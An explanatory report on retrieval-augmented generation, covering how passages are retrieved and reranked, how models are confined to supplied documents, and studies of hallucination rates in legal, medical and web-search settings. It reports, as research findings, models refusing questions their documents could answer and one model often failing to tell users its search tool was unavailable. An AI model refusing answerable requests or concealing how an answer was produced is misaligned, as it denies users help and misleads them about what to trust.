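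The software then merges the two rankings. One common method gives a passage 1/(60 + rank) points for each list it appears in. The general passage gets 1/61 + 1/62, or 0.0325, the E7 passage gets 1/63 + 1/61, or 0.0323, and the E4 passage gets only 1/62, or 0.0161. The E7 passage is now in the top two. Finally, a reranking model reads the question together with each candidate and moves the E7 passage to first place. Reranking is slower than comparing stored vectors, so it is done last, on a short list. Anthropic reranked the top 150 passages and kept 20. In its tests, a search with embeddings alone missed 5.7% of the relevant documents. Adding the context notes, keyword search and reranking cut this to 1.9%.

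After retrieval, the software combines the selected passages, the owner's question and an instruction into a prompt. Anthropic's current guide, *Reduce hallucinations*, advises developers to tell the model to use only the provided documents and to allow it to say "I don't know". For long documents, the guide suggests having the model first copy out relevant quotations and then work only from those.

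Suppose the model drafts this reply, with a link to page 31 of the manual: "E7 means that water is not draining. Clean the filter and straighten the drain hose. If the error returns, replace the pump." Before the owner sees the draft, a final step looks for a quotation to support each claim. It finds support for the first two sentences but none for replacing the pump, so it removes the third. Anthropic suggests having the model itself do this check, in which case the check can also fail.

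The decibel question goes through the same steps. The top passage is "The night programme runs more quietly than the others", with a similarity of 0.83, followed by one about gurgling sounds at 0.78. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) points out that a search by meaning always returns its top passages, even when the answer is nowhere in the collection. The company can't fix this by setting a minimum score. A minimum of 0.82 would let through the useless sentence about the night programme and block the E7 passage, which scored 0.81.

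### How the original system differed

Lewis and colleagues used Wikipedia as it stood in December 2018, split into 21 million passages of 100 words. Their system ranked passages by the top of the cosine fraction alone, without dividing by length. It then paired the question with each of the best five or ten passages separately and combined the results:

p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

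An answer scored well if highly weighted passages made it likely. Say one passage has a weight of 0.7 and gives an answer a probability of 0.9, while another has a weight of 0.3 and gives it 0.2. The answer's score is (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.2), or 0.69.

They also trained the search and the writing together on pairs of questions and answers. If a passage made the right answer more likely, the system learned to rank it higher for similar questions, so nobody had to mark which passages were relevant. Most developers now skip this training and use a finished embedding model and a finished language model. They put all the passages into one prompt and explain the task in words. This makes either model easy to replace, but the restriction then depends on the wording of the prompt.

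Keyword search was already competitive in 2020. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their trained search with BM25, a keyword search method, results got worse on most tasks but improved on checking factual claims, probably because such claims contain many names.

### Four degrees of restriction

"Answering from documents" can mean several things, and the decibel question shows how they differ.

| Restriction | Likely reply to the decibel question |
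|---|---|
| Documents offered as help | "About 44 decibels, like most modern dishwashers" |
| Documents as the only permitted source | "The manual does not give a noise level", if the model follows the instruction |
| Verbatim quotation only | "The night programme runs more quietly than the others" |
| Refusal when the evidence is judged inadequate | A fixed message that the manual does not cover this |

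The original RAG system offered the model retrieved documents as help, without restricting it to them. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that the system was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, and they counted this as an advantage. It is one if the aim is to answer as many questions as possible, but it is a risk for the dishwasher company, because the owner can't tell that the figure of 44 decibels did not come from the manual.

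Telling a model to use only the supplied documents can have a large effect on its answers. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested six commercial models on 125 questions, with and without short facts from a database. A strict prompt told them to answer "using only the provided facts", and a permissive one let them add their own knowledge. He scored answers from 0 to 1 by how well their words matched the right answer. Without facts, the models averaged 0.299 with the permissive prompt and 0.035 with the strict one. With facts about an unrelated subject, they averaged 0.231 and 0.005. The strict prompt evidently stopped the models from giving many answers they knew. Abstentions and wrong answers based on the irrelevant facts both score close to zero, so the scores do not show which the models gave instead.

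Other models ignored a similar instruction much of the time. Chen and colleagues told 12 openly available models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions for which the evidence was insufficient, and refused up to 29.7% of those for which it was sufficient. The contrast is probably due in part to the models themselves, since these had at most 32 billion parameters. The passages were also harder to recognize as insufficient than an empty list of facts, because many, like the sentence about the night programme, were on the right subject and lacked only one necessary fact.

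Recski and colleagues' system shows the user only passages copied verbatim from the source papers, so it cannot invent a sentence, but it still has to choose what to copy. In a small test with 100 question-passage pairs, the best model scored 53.6 out of 100 for matching the words that human annotators had highlighted. Allowing only quotation also rules out useful work such as comparing two programmes or simplifying an instruction.

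When a system mixes quotations with ordinary text, a prompt alone does not reliably make the quotations exact. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) wrote *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* with aircraft maintenance in mind, where a paraphrased instruction may not comply with the approved manual. When they only prompted models to put quotations in square brackets, as few as 37% of the quotations matched the source word for word. They then used software to enforce exact quotation as the model writes. Once the model opens a bracket, the software sets the probability of every token to zero unless the token continues an exact passage from the documents or closes the bracket. This raised the share of exact quotations to between 98% and 100%. The few failures probably occurred because the model produced the bracket and the next letter as a single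 token, which did not trigger the rule.

A quotation can be exact and still not answer the question. On multiple-choice medical questions, the enforced quotations contained the right answer in only 44% to 54% of cases, depending on the model.

Retrieved text is sufficient context if it contains what is needed to answer the question. A system can check for this before the model writes anything, and refuse to answer if the text is insufficient. Chen and colleagues built a small program that scores the evidence in three ways: whether it covers every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model, given all the passages together, rates them as sufficient. In tests on pairs of cases, one with sufficient evidence and one without, the program gave the sufficient case the higher score about 84% of the time on average, compared with 78% for a leading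 commercial model and 50% for chance. The check takes 36.5 milliseconds per question, less time than writing even a short answer. The company would still have to choose a cutoff score. A strict cutoff would block the decibel question more reliably, but would also reject more questions whose answers are in the manual.

### What software can enforce

Software can enforce rules about the form of an answer much more easily than rules about its meaning. For example, it can delete any link in a draft that isn't on the list of retrieved pages, so a made-up link never reaches the reader.

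Anthropic's *Citations*, a guide for developers, describes a feature that links a model's claims to passages in the supplied documents. The software splits the documents into sentences. When the model cites one, it writes only a pointer to the location, and the software copies out the text found there. Anthropic guarantees that the cited text exists in the documents, but not that every claim has a citation. It tells developers who use the feature to extract a list of facts from a document to check that each fact has a citation.

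A valid pointer also doesn't prove that the source supports the claim. For example, "Replace the pump" could have a working link to a sentence on page 31 that is about the filter. The claim would be misgrounded even though it followed every rule about links. Finding that mistake requires comparing the meaning of the claim with the meaning of the source, so a language model or a person has to do it.

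Another approach is to use a model that has little knowledge of its own to add to the retrieved documents. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text so that they learn language but few facts. On one closed-book test, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way had an accuracy of 3.8%, compared with 40.3% for one with ordinary training. Such a model is less likely to know the noise level of a typical dishwasher, but it could still make up a number.

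### A fixed collection or the open web

A company that uses a fixed collection decides what the model can read. Legal research companies advertise this as an advantage. LexisNexis, quoted by Magesh and colleagues, described its answers as grounded in a "closed universe of authoritative content". The British government similarly restricted a chatbot to government guidance.

The document collection also makes the system easy to update. Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. With the Wikipedia of the matching year, their system named about 70% of the leaders correctly. When they asked for the 2018 leaders but supplied the 2016 Wikipedia, it got 4% right. Replacing the documents updated the answers without retraining, but someone has to keep the documents current for the answers to stay accurate.

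Open web search covers far more than the manual, and it may find the D40's noise level on a retailer's site. It may also find the noise level of a different D40, or a forum post by someone who guessed. The company has not vetted these pages, so instructing the model to use only the retrieved documents protects less against false answers than it does with the manual.

Models with web access sometimes try to read pages they did not find by searching. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial research, 26.7% of the pages that Claude Fable 5 tried to read were on sites that had not appeared in its search results. The model had produced these addresses from memory. Many led to standard sources such as the US securities regulator, but addresses from memory failed more often than those found by search, partly because some did not exist. A developer could block every address that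 the search had not returned, but this would also stop the model from going directly to some official sources.

### One search or many

The E7 question needs only one search. Suppose the owner writes, "E7 came back after I cleaned the filter. Is the repair free?" The manual's repair section links a recurring E7 to a faulty drain pump, and a separate guarantee document covers the pump for five years. A single search using the owner's words could easily miss the guarantee, because the owner never mentions a pump.

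An agent is a model that chooses its own next step. It can search for the error first, learn about the pump and then search for the pump's guarantee. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes this as a loop. At each step the model retrieves something, reasons about what it has, uses another tool, or stops and answers.

*AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft design for searching company documents. The model can search the whole collection, look for a phrase within one document, open a document at a chosen line, and summarise its findings when the prompt gets too long. In a test with long web pages, it scored 49.6% for ranking a relevant page first, against 8.4% for a single search with the same search engine. Microsoft had built that engine for speed, so a fairer comparison is with the best embedding model, which scored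 27.8% with one search. The model used 2.6 times as many tokens as the single search on these questions and 7.8 times as many on long financial filings, so Suresh and colleagues send simple questions to ordinary RAG.

Repeated search changes how the restriction works, because the model now decides when it has enough evidence. For the decibel question, it could try "noise level", "sound" and "dB" before concluding that the manual has no answer, which is better grounds for abstaining than one failed search. But the Microsoft system allows at most 15 rounds by default, then requires the model to answer with whatever it has found. Unless the instructions also permit abstention at that point, the model is again under pressure to guess. Mishra and colleagues also warn that errors can compound, since each conclusion stays in the model's working notes and shapes later searches. If the agent wrongly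 decides that E7 means a faulty door, it will look up the guarantee on the door, and its answer could be wrong even if every document it cites is genuine.

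## How far do error rates fall when answers come from retrieved documents?

Retrieval usually lowers a model's error rate, but the size of the drop varies widely. On short factual questions, web search can eliminate about nine errors in ten. On legal questions that call for long answers with citations, it made almost no difference to the error rate of one of the leading models of early 2026. Some of this variation is real, and the rest comes from differences in what researchers count as an error and which answers they exclude.

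### A test of three legal research tools

In February 2024 an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in its research tool. Magesh and colleagues tested that tool, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, along with the same company's Ask Practical Law AI and LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 the same questions without giving it access to documents.

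The test had 202 questions. The researchers registered them publicly in advance, so they could not choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Another 70 were about a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote a court's opinion. The other 22 had a false premise. In one, the user wants a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on someone's solar panels.

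Most of the testing took place between 22 March and 22 April 2024. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the first results came out, so the researchers tested that tool in late May.

The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained even one false or misgrounded claim, and as accurate if it was correct and properly cited. Incomplete answers were refusals, irrelevant replies or correct statements without a source. The citation standard was stricter than the usual test of groundedness, because an answer that faithfully reported an overruled case still failed.

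To check the grading, a fourth person, who had seen only the written instructions, regraded 48 answers. The new grades matched the original ones 85.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts matches expected by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77. About one grade in seven is therefore debatable, which could account for small differences between tools but matters little for large ones.

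LLRX's research review for lawyers, *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions. All three tools with retrieval hallucinated less often. The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
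| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

### What the incomplete answers hide

Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because it answered so few questions. Out of every 100 questions, it left 62 without a complete answer, so all 17 hallucinations were among the other 38. If *h* is the share of questions with a hallucinated answer and *u* is the share with an incomplete one, the error rate among complete answers is

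h / (1 − u) = 0.17 / (1 − 0.62) = 0.45

More than two in five of its complete answers were therefore wrong or wrongly cited. The equivalent figure for GPT-4 is at least 43%, because leaving out incomplete answers can only raise the rate. By this measure, only Lexis+ AI was clearly better than GPT-4. Magesh and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and report that answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The estimate for Ask Practical Law AI is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, because the tool gave only about 77 complete answers.

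A law firm that wants to know how many false answers its staff will see needs the 17% rate. The 45% rate is more useful to a lawyer deciding whether to believe a particular answer. Neither rate measures how often a tool helps. Lexis+ AI answered more than three times as many questions accurately as Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's lawyers, not cases and statutes.

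Longer answers also have more chances to contain an error. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, Lexis+ AI's 219 and Ask Practical Law AI's 175. Suppose that each claim in an answer has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with 10 claims then has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 16 claims has a 28% chance. Westlaw's answers are longer than Lexis+ AI's by about the same proportion. Length could therefore explain much of the gap between their error rates even if their individual claims were equally reliable, although readers of the longer answers would still have more errors to find.

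GPT-4 may also have been at a disadvantage. Magesh and colleagues instructed it to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". Naboulsi later found that models invented more when asked for citations, so a more cautious prompt might have reduced GPT-4's 43% without retrieval. The Westlaw tool appears to run on GPT-4, so comparing the two is the closest the study comes to testing the same model with and without documents. But Thomson Reuters publishes little about how its tool works, and the tool's instructions and other software could account for some of the difference.

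The questions were deliberately hard, and the researchers did not intend the error rates as estimates for everyday legal work. They were testing whether retrieval had solved the problem of false answers, as the companies' advertising suggested, and found that it had not in the tools available in spring 2024.

### Legal tests since 2024

LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test, then a product called Protégé in January 2025. Thomson Reuters released a new version of its assistant CoCounsel that August. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns against applying the old figures to these products. Thomson Reuters objected at the time of the test that its internal tests had found a lower hallucination rate, but it did not publish them.

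The newer tools still make mistakes. In April 2026 a US appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, although every case it cited was real. One brief is not enough to tell how often this happens, but its errors match the pattern of 2024, when the tools often linked to real cases but described them wrongly.

Independent measurements are scarce, partly because checking answers takes so long. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reports that the law firm Paul Weiss tested one legal product for nearly a year and a half without producing hard figures, because reviewing the answers took so much work that any time saved was difficult to measure.

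Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, tested three legal tools (Alexi, Midpage and Counsel Stack) and ChatGPT in July 2025. The legal tools scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT scored 80% and human lawyers scored 69%, LLRX reports. Accuracy dropped by 14 percentage points on questions that required a survey of the law in all 50 US states. All four products used retrieval, since ChatGPT had web search, so the test cannot show how much retrieval contributed. The results suggest that a specialised legal database is not always better than the open web. LLRX concludes that about one answer in five contained errors, but an accuracy score does not separate false answers from incomplete ones.

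In a randomised trial in late 2024, Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students complete legal tasks with a retrieval tool called Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview or with no AI. The trial measured hallucinations in the students' work, which is closer to what a client would receive than the tools' raw output. Work done with Vincent AI contained hallucinations at about the same rate as work done without AI. Students who used o1-preview, which had no retrieval, wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations. The students could correct the software's answers, so these results reflect their checking as well as the tools. The two tools also ran on different models, so retrieval may not be the only reason for the difference.

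### The same models with different documents

The effect of the documents is easier to isolate when the model stays the same. In *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) built six chatbots to answer questions about cancer, three with GPT-4 and three with GPT-3.5. One chatbot for each model used the Cancer Information Service, a website that Japan's National Cancer Center writes and reviews. Another used the top results of a Google search, and the third used no documents.

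Each chatbot answered the same 62 questions in Japanese. The cancer website covered 31 of them. The researchers based the other 31 on posts to a public question-and-answer site, after confirming that the cancer website did not cover them. The prompt told the models to say so if they did not know the answer.

A reviewer with eight years of hospital experience graded the answers and referred doubtful ones to a senior physician. Hallucinations included invented names, false statements, and any unsupported claim that could cause medical harm. For example, a statement that eating a lot of sugar "may potentially" speed up a cancer counted despite the hedge. Vague but harmless answers were not counted as hallucinations.

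| Model | Documents | Questions answered, out of 62 | Hallucinated answers | Share of all questions | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Cancer website | 22 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | Google results | 30 | 8 | 13% | 27% |
| GPT-4 | None | 62 | 23 | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 | Cancer website | 30 | 2 | 3% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Google results | 50 | 14 | 23% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 62 | 25 | 40% | 40% |

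With the cancer website, both models made far fewer errors, whether measured as a share of all questions or only of those they answered. With Google, the benefit depends heavily on which measure is used. GPT-4's error rate fell from 37% to 13% of all questions, a drop of nearly two thirds, but only to 27% of the questions it answered, because much of the apparent improvement came from answering less often.

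The chatbots that used the cancer website were usually right when they refused to answer. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both refused all 31 questions that the site did not cover, but answered all of them when they had no documents. GPT-4 also refused nine of the 31 questions that the site did cover. GPT-3.5 refused only one of those, but it hallucinated twice. A hospital choosing between them would have to decide whether two harmful answers are worse than eight extra refusals.

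Google's effect differed between the two sets of questions. On topics that the cancer website covered, GPT-4 was wrong in 2 of its 14 answers (14%) with Google and in 12 of 31 (39%) without documents. On the other topics, it was wrong in 6 of 16 answers (38%) with Google and 11 of 31 (35%) without. GPT-3.5's error rate on those topics rose from 32% without documents to 50% with Google. Many of these questions have no well-supported answer. When the researchers asked which mushroom is most effective against cancer, both Google chatbots named the turkey tail, for which the researchers found no adequate evidence. The researchers did not check the web pages behind the answers, but they suspect that some of the pages were unreliable, in which case the chatbots may have given wrong answers even when they reported their sources accurately.

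These numbers are small, so GPT-4's perfect record does not prove that its true error rate was zero. A chatbot that was wrong one time in ten would still have about a 10% chance of giving 22 answers without an error. With both models combined, the researchers estimated that the odds of a hallucination were 9.4 times as high with Google as with the cancer website. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 17.5, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size.

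*Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, a study of patients preparing to give informed consent, also compared ChatGPT with and without a supplied document of frequently asked questions. Hallucinations fell significantly with the document. In four of the five hallucinations that remained, the document did not contain the information the patient wanted.

### Web search on newer models

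The cancer study used models that were already old when it was published. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking, both from late 2025, with and without web search. The questions covered law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming, and most of the legal ones came from Magesh and colleagues. A second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three answers.

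The models had to cite sources for their factual claims. For the first three subjects, an automated judge took up to five claims from each answer, found the cited sources and read the full text where it could. It marked a claim as hallucinated if the reference was wrong or the source did not support the claim. For programming, it looked for software packages or functions that do not exist, and failed the whole answer if it found one. Two postgraduate students checked the judge on about 120 claims from the research questions. The judge agreed with them 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim.

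The table shows hallucination rates without search and then with it.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Academic research | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

On average, search halved the error rate for Claude and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2. The rate rose slightly in two cases, Claude on programming and GPT-5.2 on law. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that search helped in either case.

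With search, Claude's error rate was close to 30% in all four subjects, so the size of its improvement depended almost entirely on its error rate without search. That rate was highest for medical guidelines and academic research, where Claude had to cite specialised documents from memory, and those subjects therefore show the largest drops.

The test also counts a true claim as hallucinated if the cited source does not support it, so it measures citation as much as truth. On the academic research questions, search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the source did not support fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Search was therefore better at preventing invented papers than at preventing incorrect descriptions of real ones.

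Results are much better on short questions. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search on SimpleQA, so at most 4.9% of its answers were wrong. In the closed-book experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 was wrong on 44% of the same questions. The two results imply that the error rate fell by nearly 90%, although they come from separate tests, perhaps with different settings. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are estimated to be wrong, so the benchmark can measure little further improvement.

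Google's FACTS tests also show higher scores with search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 scored 55.8% on the closed-book questions and 77.7% on the search questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% and 73.2%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. These differences do not isolate the effect of search, because each part of FACTS has its own questions. Higher accuracy also does not always mean fewer errors, because a model that often abstains can become more accurate by answering more questions. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, abstained on about a third of the questions in SimpleQA.

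Everyday conversations are easier than HalluHard. OpenAI measured errors in real ChatGPT conversations in 2025 with web browsing available. For GPT-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were incorrect, and 4.8% of answers contained at least one major incorrect claim. Counting only major errors lowers the second figure considerably. The answers averaged 7.2 correct claims each, so a 4.5% error rate implies about one incorrect claim for every three answers. Magesh and colleagues would have failed an answer for any incorrect claim, major or not.

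The older GPT-4o got 12.9% of claims wrong. The newer model made about two thirds fewer errors per claim, even though both could browse the web. Comparing an old closed-book model with a new one that can search would therefore overstate how much retrieval reduces errors.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations that users had flagged for mistakes. This compares two different models, so it doesn't measure how much search reduces errors. Another test gave the models tasks that would normally need a search, but made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra. Users may therefore mistake an answer produced without search for one based on web results, though this is less likely with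 Astra.

### Why the results have no meaningful average

These results can't be combined into one statement, such as "retrieval cuts hallucination by half", because they measure different things. Magesh and colleagues counted answers with at least one error, Fan and colleagues mostly counted individual claims, and Nishisako and colleagues counted answers that could harm a patient. Claude's 33.0% on the legal part of HalluHard matches Westlaw's 33% in 2024, and many of the questions are the same. But Claude's figure is a share of claims, so the share of its answers with at least one faulty claim is probably much higher than a third.

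HalluHard scores programming by the answer and the other subjects by the claim, so even its average mixes the two units. Without programming, Claude's average drop in error rate is 57% instead of 50%, and GPT-5.2's is 25% instead of 29%.

The choice of questions can affect error rates more than retrieval does. GPT-5-thinking got 64.8% of HalluHard wrong without search. With browsing, it got only about 1% of claims wrong on a group of public tests that OpenAI used, including LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics. Fan and colleagues point out that models in the GPT-5 family can get down to about 1% on LongFact without browsing, so browsing alone can't explain why the second figure is 98% lower.

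The baseline error rate also varies. In an earlier study of more than 800,000 legal questions, which LLRX also describes, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time. Lexis+ AI's 17% would be a 71% reduction from that figure, but it is a 60% reduction from GPT-4's 43% on the same questions Lexis+ AI answered.

The comparisons in HalluHard, the cancer study and the informed-consent study are the most informative about retrieval because they hold the model fixed. The cancer study also compares two sets of documents, but its chatbots used different search software for the website and for Google, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the documents. Even in these studies, retrieval can change how many questions a model answers, how long its answers are and which sources it cites, all of which affect the measured error rate. For anyone choosing a system, its error rate on questions like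 their own and the share it leaves unanswered are more useful than a percentage reduction. For example, Claude's error rate fell by 66% on medical guidelines and by 26% on law, but the remaining rates differed by less than four percentage points.

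## Why do errors remain after the documents are supplied?

An answer can go wrong at any step between the document collection and the final sentence. The documents may be false or out of date. The search may miss the right passage, or find passages on the right subject that lack the answer. Passages may contradict each other, and the model may misread a good passage or add something to it. Each fault needs its own repair. A better search engine, for example, won't correct an outdated manual or stop the model from misreading a number in it.

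### An example of each fault

A model can give a false answer because the supplied documents are out of date. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models about the video game Minecraft and supplied wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. The wiki did not cover copper horse armour until that July. When asked how many armour points it provides, Qwen3 32B replied that it "is not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0. The right answer is 4. The pages were accurate for March, so the model could not have found this answer by reading them more carefully.

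In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a typical RAG system and sorted its errors, including those in the later steps, into 16 types. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the system gave a vague answer about location, climate and topography. The best passage explained that "the country" faces the part of the Pacific where 60% of the world's typhoons form, but the search ranked it too low because it didn't name the Philippines.

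Another question asked which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium trades on. The collection did not contain the answer, but some highly ranked passages looked relevant and mentioned New York, and the model answered "The New York Stock Exchange".

Conflicting passages can cause a different error. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Perplexity, a search engine that writes answers from web pages. Asked in September 2025 whether everyone should get vaccinated, Perplexity retrieved pages with differing views but answered that everyone should, without mentioning exceptions such as severe allergies.

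A model can have the right passage and still get the answer wrong. Leung and colleagues' system added two numbers that should not have been combined, and so reported that a company had cut its liabilities by $50 million when the figure was $30 million. It also said that a patient had a history of Parkinson's disease, which the hospital records did not mention.

Whether errors come mainly from the search missing pages or from the model misreading them depends on the model. *VELD-QA* (2026), a test on long documents, compares models' scores when they receive exactly the necessary pages with their scores when a search picks three pages. With the search, the scores of the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra fell by only 1.9 to 4.2 points if it found every necessary page, but by 35 to 39 points if it missed one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, lost 25.9 points even when the search found every necessary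 page. In 87% of the errors that the Gemini 2.5 models made despite having every necessary page, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. A company using a recent model should probably check its search first.

### What makes context sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question and a set of passages as having sufficient context if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the passages.

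*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a later article by two of the researchers, gives an example. The question is which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage placing the room at CERN is sufficient, while one explaining that the error can come from a mistyped address is very relevant but insufficient.

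The definition allows a reader to combine several facts, but not to supply a missing one. A passage that says only "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. It does if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. Software can run this test before the model writes anything because, unlike a test of groundedness, it doesn't need an answer to compare with the passages. Passages can pass the test even if they are false.

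Joren and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, apply the definition. It agreed with human judgments on 93% of 115 test cases, so they used it to sort three public sets of questions. In Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts, 55.4% of the 500 questions they sampled had insufficient context.

Their most quoted result is that Google's Gemma 2 27B answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. The questions must have come from Musique, because 66.1% is 183 of its 277 questions with insufficient documents, and neither of the other two sets fits that percentage. The first rate covers all 500 questions and the second only those 277, which may be harder. But even if all 51 errors made without documents had been among the 277, the error rate on them would have been only 18%, so most of the rise must come from the documents.

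The 115 cases with human labels show more clearly how several models performed, although all of them date from 2024. Each cell below gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, in that order.

| Model | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 / 11 / 3 | 10 / 54 / 37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84 / 2 / 14 | 10 / 50 / 40 |
| GPT-4o | 83 / 5 / 13 | 23 / 62 / 15 |
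| Gemma 2 27B | 71 / 3 / 25 | 10 / 56 / 35 |

Perfect retrieval would not have eliminated the errors, since every model got some questions wrong even with sufficient context. The models also got some questions right with insufficient context, and on the three larger sets the leading models did so 35% to 62% of the time. Some of those questions had a yes-or-no answer, which a model can guess. In other cases the model filled the gap from memory, or the automatic sorting had misclassified the context. A system that refused to answer whenever the context was insufficient would lose all these correct answers, which matters if the aim is to be right as often as possible, but not if every answer must rest on a document.

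### Telling the model to abstain

Telling a model to say when the documents lack the answer does not always prevent errors. Chen and colleagues tested 12 models with this instruction, and all of them still answered many questions when the evidence was insufficient and refused some when it was sufficient.

A model that judges evidence badly can both answer when the documents are insufficient and refuse when they are sufficient, and better judgment can reduce both errors. Qwen3-0.6B answered 53.7% of the insufficient cases and also had the highest rate of needless refusal, 29.7%. The much larger Qwen3-32B did better on both counts, with 48.7% and 11.7%. SmolLM2-135M, the smallest model, rarely refused at all. It answered 99.3% of the insufficient cases and refused 0.3% of the sufficient ones.

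Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models on 700 Minecraft questions that were answerable from the supplied wiki and 300 that were not. The models could also use information from their training, and the researchers checked whether any had already learned the newer facts. They counted an abstention as correct only if the response stated that the model lacked the information. A response that copper horse armour does not exist did not count, because old documents cannot establish that.

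| | No documents | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

Documents made the Minecraft models more likely to abstain, whereas they multiplied Gemma's wrong answers. Gemma gave few wrong answers without documents, so there was a lot of room for it to become less cautious. The Minecraft models without documents mostly invented an answer or denied that the item existed. The wiki may have helped by showing what information was missing. Gemma 4 31B, a newer model in the same family as Gemma, answered that its pages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour.

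In this test, further searches reduced correct abstention by 10 percentage points and barely improved accuracy. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after searching again it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. Supplying ten passages instead of five had a similar effect on average. Each additional passage is another chance to find something that resembles an answer. The model was also asked whether its context was sufficient, which may have encouraged it to decide that it was. The experiment cannot separate these two effects.

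Accuracy rose with model size, but correct abstention had no significant association with size or release date. One would expect this if developers mainly select models for right answers.

### Checking the evidence first

Chen and colleagues use the question "When was Parasite's director born?" to illustrate what their evidence-checking program has to do. One passage names the film's director as Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his birth year, 1969. Together they are enough to answer the question. If a passage about the film's awards replaces the second one, every passage is still about the film or its director, but none gives the birth year.

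The program's three checks work as follows:

- It splits the question into short overlapping pieces and looks for a passage that matches each. In the altered example, nothing should match "born" well.
- A small model trained to pick answers out of text compares its best candidate in each passage with the option that the passage has no answer.
- A language model with 1.5 billion parameters processes the question and the top passages together. It doesn't write anything. The program measures how closely the model's internal activity resembles the pattern it showed for sufficient evidence in training examples.

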